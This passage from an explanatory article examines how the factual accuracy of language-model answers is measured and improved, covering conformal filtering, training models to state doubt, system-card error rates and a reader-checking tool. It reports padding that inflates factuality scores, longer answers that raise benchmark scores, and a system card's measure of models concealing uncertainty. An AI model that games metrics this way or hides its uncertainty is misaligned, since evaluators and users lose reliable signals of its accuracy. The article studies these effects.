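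Padding can also directly inflate a fact-checker's scores. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) studied measures of how well a summary agrees with its source. Ramprasad and Wallace added either the phrase "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary matches the document. This raised the scores from several specialised models by 0.10 to 0.15 out of 1, about as much as correcting real errors did. In one hand-picked case, the score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76. Scores from GPT-4o mini, which judged the summaries from a written prompt, barely changed.

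### Saying less with a guarantee

A model can also become more accurate by making fewer or vaguer claims. If it is unsure which farm Abraham Lincoln was born on, it can name only the state. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, call this backing off and use conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to decide how far to back off. Their software removes the claims with the lowest confidence scores, as Bouchard and colleagues later did, but it sets the cutoff to meet a chosen target for correctness.

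This requires a calibration set of n responses with a label for every claim. For each response, the software finds the highest score of any false claim, since a cutoff just above that score would remove every error. It sorts these n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 49 responses and an α of 0.2, that is the 40th score. A cutoff just above it would remove every false claim from 40 of the 49 responses.

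Now suppose a new prompt comes from the same source as the calibration prompts. The highest score of a false claim in the new response is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 positions when ranked with the other 49. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 40, where the cutoff removes it. In general,

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof doesn't require good confidence scores. Random scores would satisfy it too, but the software would have to remove far more text.

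The guarantee assumes that calibration prompts and new prompts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A calibration set about famous people wouldn't meet this assumption if a user asks about obscure ones. The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so a system can meet an 80% target overall and still fail on most questions about one subject. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) aims for guarantees that hold for each prompt, and uses 300 responses in each of eight categories to get enough data. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the original guarantee did not hold when the prompts differed from the calibration set or when the context included distracting text.

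Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's responses to 50 prompts from each of three sets. They scored each claim by how many of five other samples included it, and removed claims with low scores. For biographies, the share of responses with no false claims rose from about 25% to 80%, and about half of the claims remained. Removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points on Natural Questions, and removing a tenth raised it by a similar amount on mathematics problems. The filtered biography of the journalist Michael Valpy kept his profession and newspaper but lost his date and place of birth. When the researchers repeatedly split each set into halves for calibration and testing, the results averaged close to the target but had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

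Repeated errors make this trade-off worse. A false claim that appears in all five samples gets the highest support score, so any cutoff that removes it also removes the best-supported true claims. If enough calibration responses contain such errors, the software meets its target by removing nearly all claims.

An empty response has no false claims, so it counts as a success. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) measured how often this happens in a system that searches for documents before answering. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B on 60 questions from each of three sets. The table gives the results for a target of 95%.

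| Model and question set | Responses with any text left | Claims kept | Non-empty responses with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

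For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, these figures imply that about 98% of all responses met the standard, but 83% of them were empty. Without the filter, 65% of the responses had full support and none were empty. The table doesn't compare the two models fairly, because each one split and labelled its own claims. The confidence scores came from the similarity between claims and retrieved passages, and a better score might have kept more text.

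Stricter targets don't necessarily select better claims. In a simpler system tested in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), raising the target from 80% to 95% reduced the share of claims kept from 67% to 11%. The share of kept claims that were supported fell slightly, from 90% to 87%, but the share of non-empty responses in which every claim was supported rose from 77% to 89%, partly because the responses were shorter.

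Chen and colleagues therefore propose reporting how many responses still contain text after filtering and how accurate those responses are. They also measure "sufficient correctness", meaning whether a response contains enough correct information for a reader to work out the answer. A response to a question about a film's release date would fail if filtering kept the director and cast but removed the date.

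### Stating doubt claim by claim

A reader can't tell what a filter has removed. A model could instead admit that it doesn't know a fact, for example by writing "I am not sure when Halvorsen won the prize." In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to do this. GPT-4o split the models' own responses into claims, checked them, and rewrote some of the false ones as statements of doubt. The models first learned to imitate the revised responses, then trained on pairs in which the better response expressed doubt about false claims and the worse one left them unchanged or expressed doubt about true ones.

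Factual precision on biographies, measured only on the claims that a model states without doubt, rose from 39% to 65% for Mistral and from 52% to 71% for Llama. Mistral's responses made fewer claims on average as its precision rose, as the table shows. WildHallu, in the last two rows, is a set of subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots.

| Prompts | Training | True claims | False claims | Statements of doubt |
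|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Before | 17.7 | 27.9 | – |
| Biographies | After | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | Before | 28.4 | 4.6 | – |
| LongFact | After | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallu | Before | 20.8 | 8.3 | – |
| WildHallu | After | 18.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

On biographies, the model avoided about four false claims for every true claim it lost, but on LongFact it lost nearly three true claims for every false one it avoided. Only 55% of its statements of doubt on LongFact were specific and concerned something the model got wrong when asked separately, compared with 81% on biographies. People rated responses as less helpful when the target share of doubtful claims was 60% instead of 20%.

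Open-ended responses are hard to compare because one model may express doubt about a birthday and another about a hobby. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up benchmark from the same group, fixes the facts that each response must cover. A prompt about *The Godfather*, for example, asks for its director, producer, cast, release date, running time, language and awards. The benchmark has about 4,000 such prompts on people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, along with a separate short question for each fact.

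The researchers first asked each model every short question five times. They counted a fact as known if at least one answer was right and as unknown if none was. They then asked for the long response and told the model to express doubt where appropriate. The ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, stated 79% to 96% of the known facts correctly but expressed doubt about only 1% to 6% of the unknown ones.

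Training on long responses raised the share of unknown facts that Llama 3 8B expressed doubt about from 1% to 41%, but the share of known facts it stated correctly fell from 82% to 58%. The overall share of facts it handled well, by stating a known fact correctly or doubting an unknown one, hardly changed, from 50.7% to 51.1%. These figures imply that about 62% of the facts were known, so out of every 100 facts, the model stated about 15 fewer known facts correctly and expressed doubt about 15 more unknown ones. Training on a mixture of long and short examples gave a somewhat better overall share of 53.6%.

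Some of this apparent loss may be sensible caution. If a model gives the right date one time in five, it has a 67% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, so the benchmark will usually count that date as known and any doubt about it as a mistake. But the test does catch errors that a model repeats, because it compares the answers with a key.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to attach a number to each claim. Their method, CURE, has the model reason about a question and then list its claims with a confidence from 0 to 1 for each. The model first learns the format and practises making claims that are relevant and checkable. It then trains on pairs of responses that make the same claims, where the better one has confidence levels that match the facts more closely. In the last stage, it receives a reward for accurate claims:

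reward = Σ (z − ε)

where z is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and ε is a fixed cost per claim. This stage adjusts only the text of the claims, so it gives the model no direct reward for inflating its confidence. When Liu and Wang trained accuracy and confidence together, about 95% of the confidence levels ended up above 0.9. After training, a user can choose a cutoff, which they set at 0.8, and the final response shows the confidence for each remaining claim.

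With Llama 3.1 8B, CURE raised the share of true claims from 75% to 90% on LongFact and from 46% to 66% on biographies. A rival method that rewarded accuracy, detail and relevance reached 79% and 47%. Part of the gain may come from how the responses were split into claims, because CURE lists its own claims while separate software extracted those of the other models. The confidence levels separated true claims from false ones only moderately well. Their AUROC on LongFact was 0.67, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the original model's token probabilities. On biographies it was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the token-probability score.

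To check whether the model was simply saying less, Liu and Wang measured recall against reference lists of facts on another set of questions. Their curves show higher accuracy and recall than the original model across the workable settings. Recall fell when ε was 1.0. At that setting, a true claim adds nothing to the score and a false one subtracts a full point, so the model gains nothing by making a claim.

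### The price of a false fact

A single score for a response has to weigh true facts against false ones. Suppose each true fact adds one point and each false one subtracts c points. A biography with 40 true and 10 false claims scores 40 − 10c, and one with 10 true claims and no false ones scores 10. The longer biography scores higher if c is below 3 and lower if c is above 3. If the facts are equally valuable, the ranking of two responses is the same for every positive c only when one has at least as many true facts as the other and no more false ones.

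The measures in this section differ in how heavily they penalize false claims, even when their formulas contain no explicit penalty. One way to compare them is by how likely a further claim must be to be true before adding it raises the expected score.

| Measure | Chance of being true that a further claim needs |
|---|---|
| Factual precision | More than the response's current precision |
| F1@K, with fewer than K true facts | More than half the current score |
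| CURE's reward, with ε at 0.6 | More than 60% |

If 95% of a response's claims are true, adding one that is 90% likely to be true lowers its expected precision. F1@K can reward much less certain claims. The long biography has an F1@64 of 0.70, so adding a claim with a 36% chance of being true would raise its expected score. Once a response has K true facts, more facts no longer improve recall, so a new claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being true is above roughly the current precision. CURE's reward always adds 0.4 for a true claim and subtracts 0.6 for a false one, so c is 1.5.

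The choice of measure can reverse a real result. On LongFact, the training in *LoGU* raised Mistral's factual precision from 86% to 91%, but its F1@64, calculated from the average numbers of claims, fell from 0.59 to 0.50. The trained model is better only if a false fact does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a true one does good, and this calculation gives no credit for the statements of doubt. On biographies, it is better if the harm is more than about a quarter of the good, which most readers would probably accept.

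Another option is to fix the risk and count what remains. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes judging conformal methods by how many claims they keep while meeting the same guarantee. This ranks methods without setting how much an error counts against a lost claim, but someone still has to choose the target. In the HotpotQA experiment, raising the target from 80% to 95% removed most of the text.

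A better model can sometimes make more true claims and fewer false ones. CURE has higher recall, and if it also made fewer false claims, it would be an improvement however true and false claims are weighted. The curves don't establish that it does, because they measure accuracy and recall on different sets of questions. A filter alone can't improve both, since it can only remove claims, and it removes some true ones unless its scores separate them perfectly from the false ones.

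The harm from an error or omission also varies between facts in the same response. A wrong dose in a medical summary can do far more harm than a wrong publication date, and a missing dose may matter more than ten missing dates. Core's weights don't capture this, because they measure how hard a fact is to guess, and a patient's dose may be easier to guess than the name of the drug's inventor.

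## Evidence from deployed assistants and their readers

Most of the experiments so far used benchmark questions. OpenAI also tests its models on ChatGPT conversations and publishes the results in system cards, which describe how it tested a new model. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), it used conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It measured whether Astra's response contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest at settings that allow very little reasoning.

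OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), about an August update to ChatGPT's models, covers both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. OpenAI used three sets of prompts: fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, conversations with flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The new Sol reduced error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. Luna, a smaller model, reduced them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI chose these prompts to be hard, so the rates don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use.

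### GPT-5 and the models it replaced

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates for models that could browse the web while answering prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access looked for errors and classed them as major or minor. The claim-level rate counts both kinds, but the response-level rate counts only responses with at least one major error. The table's figures come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning model, succeeded o3, and the faster GPT-5 Main succeeded GPT-4o.

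| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The claim-level rate fell by 65% and the response-level rate by 78% from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. The same rates fell by 26% and 44%, respectively, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Main.

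Part of the difference could come from length, since the figures imply that o3 made about 8.8 claims per response, right or wrong, and GPT-5 Thinking about 7.5. But length doesn't explain all of it. If errors were independent and every error counted, about 70% of o3's responses and 29% of GPT-5 Thinking's would contain at least one, a fall of only 58%. So a smaller share of GPT-5 Thinking's errors may have been major, or its errors may have been concentrated in fewer responses, or both. If errors were independent, major ones would have made up about 22% of o3's false claims and 14% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The published rates aren't enough to determine how much of the change came from severity and how much from concentration.

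Both GPT-5 models also made fewer true claims than their predecessors. GPT-5 Thinking made about 0.8 fewer false claims per response than o3 and 0.5 fewer true ones, so its responses are better overall if a false claim does at least two thirds as much harm as a true one does good. GPT-5 Main made about 0.4 fewer false claims than GPT-4o but 0.9 fewer true ones, so its responses are better overall only if a false claim does at least about 2.4 times as much harm as a true one does good. This comparison treats all true claims as equally valuable, but some of those missing from the GPT-5 responses may have been padding.

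The same model can have a very different error rate on other prompts. Without web search, GPT-5 Thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of the hard factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 46% for o3. The smaller GPT-5 Thinking Mini was wrong on 26%, compared with 75% for its predecessor, o4-mini. But it was also right slightly less often, on 22% of questions compared with 24%. It made fewer errors because it declined to answer about half of the questions.

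### How far to trust the automatic grader

To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted from responses. Their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did, which they took as support for using it.

A 75% agreement rate between people and the grader is hard to interpret without knowing which claims the people checked. If the grader marks 5% of claims as false, someone who approves every claim without reading it will agree with the grader 95% of the time. Their sample may have had an unusually high share of doubtful claims, which would make agreement harder.

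Comparisons between models are safer than absolute rates if the grader makes similar mistakes on each model. Even then, the grader's mistakes matter more as models improve. If it wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a model that makes no errors will appear to have a 2% error rate. A model that halves its real error rate from 2% to 1% will appear to improve only from about 4% to 3%.

### Working back to the number of claims

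OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, defines the two rates the same way. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing, its error rate was below 1% in each of five areas, including tax, law and current events. A news article by Lyubimova gives its overall error rates as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses.

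In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, the announcement of the model, the company attributes the gap between the two rates to the number of claims in a response. If errors are independent, the two rates imply a number of claims, n:

1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ = 0.058

This gives an n of about 7.4, so a response would contain roughly seven claims.

The estimate of seven claims per response is too low because the two percentages use different thresholds. The 0.8% includes minor errors, while the 5.8% excludes responses with only minor errors. If half of the errors were major, only 0.4% of claims would contain one, and it would take about 15 claims per response to reach 5.8%. If errors cluster in the same responses, the number would be higher still, so seven is close to the minimum.

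The GPT-5 card allows a check of the method because OpenAI also published the number of correct claims per response. For GPT-5 Thinking, with rates of 4.5% and 4.8%, the same calculation gives about one claim per response, but the actual figure was about 7.5.

Error rates from different cards can't be compared either. Lyubimova reports that GPT-5 Thinking had errors in 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses in the GPT-5.2 comparison, against 4.5% and 4.8% in its own card four months earlier. The claim-level rate fell to about a quarter of its earlier value, but the response-level rate rose. Splitting responses into smaller claims could explain part of this, and the prompts or the grader's standards may also have changed. By the August 2026 update, OpenAI was counting responses with any factual error, so those rates would be higher than the earlier ones even for an unchanged model.

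### More claims, more chances of an error

A model's individual claims can become more accurate with little change in how often its responses contain an error. On conversations where users had flagged errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the gap to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

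Taken literally, an improvement of 23% in the chance of being correct means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims on these conversations were true. OpenAI may instead have meant that the error rate fell by 23%. If it fell from 10% to 7.7%, and errors were independent, the share of responses with an error would fall from 65% to 55% at 10 claims per response. If the new model made 12 or 13 claims per response instead of 10, the share would fall only to about 63%, a relative drop of 3%.

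This change helps a user who looks up one fact in the response, and may help one who wanted the extra facts, but it barely helps a user who reads and relies on the whole response.

Extra length instead raises scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI includes in the same cards. Graders score each response against a list of criteria written for that conversation, and a longer response has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points, on a scale of 100, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1, which averaged 4,222 characters, scored 64.2 before this adjustment and 50.9 after it. GPT-5, which averaged 2,904, scored 63.1 before and 57.7 after. So a model that writes more can have a larger share of responses with an error and a higher unadjusted HealthBench score, even if its individual claims are just as reliable.

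### Errors that would come back

None of these rates show whether a model would repeat an error. Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts once each and makes a major error on 50 of them, a response-level rate of 5%. It might always fail on those 50 prompts and never on the others, or it might have a 5% chance of failing on every prompt. If OpenAI ran the same prompts again, the model would fail on the same 50 in the first case. In the second, it would fail on about 50 prompts, but only two or three of them would be the same as before. Sampling several responses to each prompt could catch many of the errors in the second case, but none in the first if the model also worded the false claim the same way each time.

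OpenAI's test of Astra comes closer to this question because it records whether a particular error recurs. But it compares a new model with an earlier one. If Astra avoids an error that GPT-5.5 made, this could be because Astra knows the fact, or because GPT-5.5 would also have got it right on a second attempt.

The choice of conversations can also favour the newer model. The commentator Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, points out that tests on existing failures should in theory give any new model a small edge. The size of the edge depends on whether the old model repeats its errors. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of questions, their failures are unrelated, and the test consists of questions that users flagged because the old model failed on them. If the old model always fails on the same questions, it gets every flagged question wrong and the new model gets only 10% wrong, although they are equally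 accurate overall. If the old model's failures are random, both get about 10% wrong and the test is fair.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations but reproduced the flagged errors significantly less often. This suggests that in some conversations Sol avoided the known error but made a different one, which would fit the earlier experiments in which two models often failed on different questions.

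The same card has some evidence on whether ChatGPT conceals uncertainty from users. OpenAI had Sol rewrite the last response in past ChatGPT conversations, and another model checked the results for several kinds of misbehaviour. Concealed uncertainty was about 10% less common than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI used a loose threshold for significance and didn't correct for testing many categories, so the change may be due to chance.

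### Where readers look for errors

Even if a system could score every claim well, a reader would still have to decide which claims to check. *U-Lens* began with interviews to find out how people decide. Twelve daily users of language models read a biography, an account of a historical event and a scientific explanation, all written by a small model, Qwen3 8B. The researchers chose topics that most people would recognise but not know in detail. Participants highlighted anything that seemed doubtful and explained why.

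Some participants doubted a single date, some a whole paragraph, and some the relation between two statements, whereas the software in earlier sections divides text into claims. One participant noticed that a text described an object as observed in 1054 and later as first detected in 1968. Scoring each claim alone could miss this, because either statement might look plausible without the other.

People were often suspicious of exact dates, numbers and names, and of vague wording. They usually preferred to check names and dates with a web search, but were more likely to ask the model to explain vague passages. They let some doubts go, especially if a point seemed unimportant or hard to check. Several wanted software to show them the most doubtful parts first, with more detail only on request.

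### Five checks for one response

The researchers then built a tool, also called U-Lens, that highlights doubtful words, sentences, passages and relations in a response and lists them by priority. For each item, it explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching the web or asking another model. For words, sentences and passages, the priority is one minus the estimated probability that the text is factually supported. A small statistical model estimates this probability from signals recorded while the language model was generating the response. The researchers labelled 7,059 pieces of text from 150 responses, used 120 responses to choose and train the statistical model, and kept the other 30 to test it.

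The researchers tested U-Lens with 18 people aged 18 to 26. Each participant imagined preparing background material for a group assignment and could make up to five checks on a long response before passing it to a teammate. Everyone did this once with U-Lens and once, on a different topic, with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same statistical model, and the researchers varied which one participants used first.

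| Measure | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on text with no error, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct verdicts on the checked text | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate, out of 5 | 3.59 | 2.75 |
| Mental demand, out of 7 | 3.94 | 5.56 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct verdicts. U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but the study didn't establish that it helped them judge those items correctly. With U-Lens, nearly every item they checked contained an error, yet more than a quarter of their verdicts were wrong, so they must have failed to recognise about one in four of the errors they checked.

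Unlike the other display, U-Lens marked smaller pieces of text, ranked them, explained the concern and suggested an action, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. In interviews, 15 of the 18 participants said U-Lens reduced their workload, and many credited the ranking. Participants took the tool's main suggestion in only 43 of 90 checks, so they weren't simply following instructions. Eight complained that the explanations were too long or repetitive.

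The responses also contained far more errors than those of a current assistant, because they came from an 8-billion-parameter model and the researchers left out nearly flawless responses. Suppose a tool flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If 40% of the claims are false, about 84% of its flags are correct. At GPT-5 Thinking's false-claim rate of 4.5%, about 27% of the flags are correct, and at the 0.8% given for GPT-5.2 Thinking, about 6% are. As assistants become more accurate, most of the flagged claims readers check would be true unless the scores improve too.

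Thirteen participants said U-Lens highlighted details they would normally have assumed were correct, and one gave birthplace and childhood home as examples. The false claim that Ines Halvorsen, the invented chemist, grew up in Bergen is one such detail.

But highlights can make readers less careful with unmarked text. Six participants worried that the tool fragmented their reading or narrowed their attention, and one said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". This matters most for errors the model repeats. A claim's priority score depends on signals from the model that wrote it, so if that model always writes Bergen with high confidence, the tool will probably leave it unmarked. A reader who relies on the highlights may then skip the random checks that might have caught the mistake.
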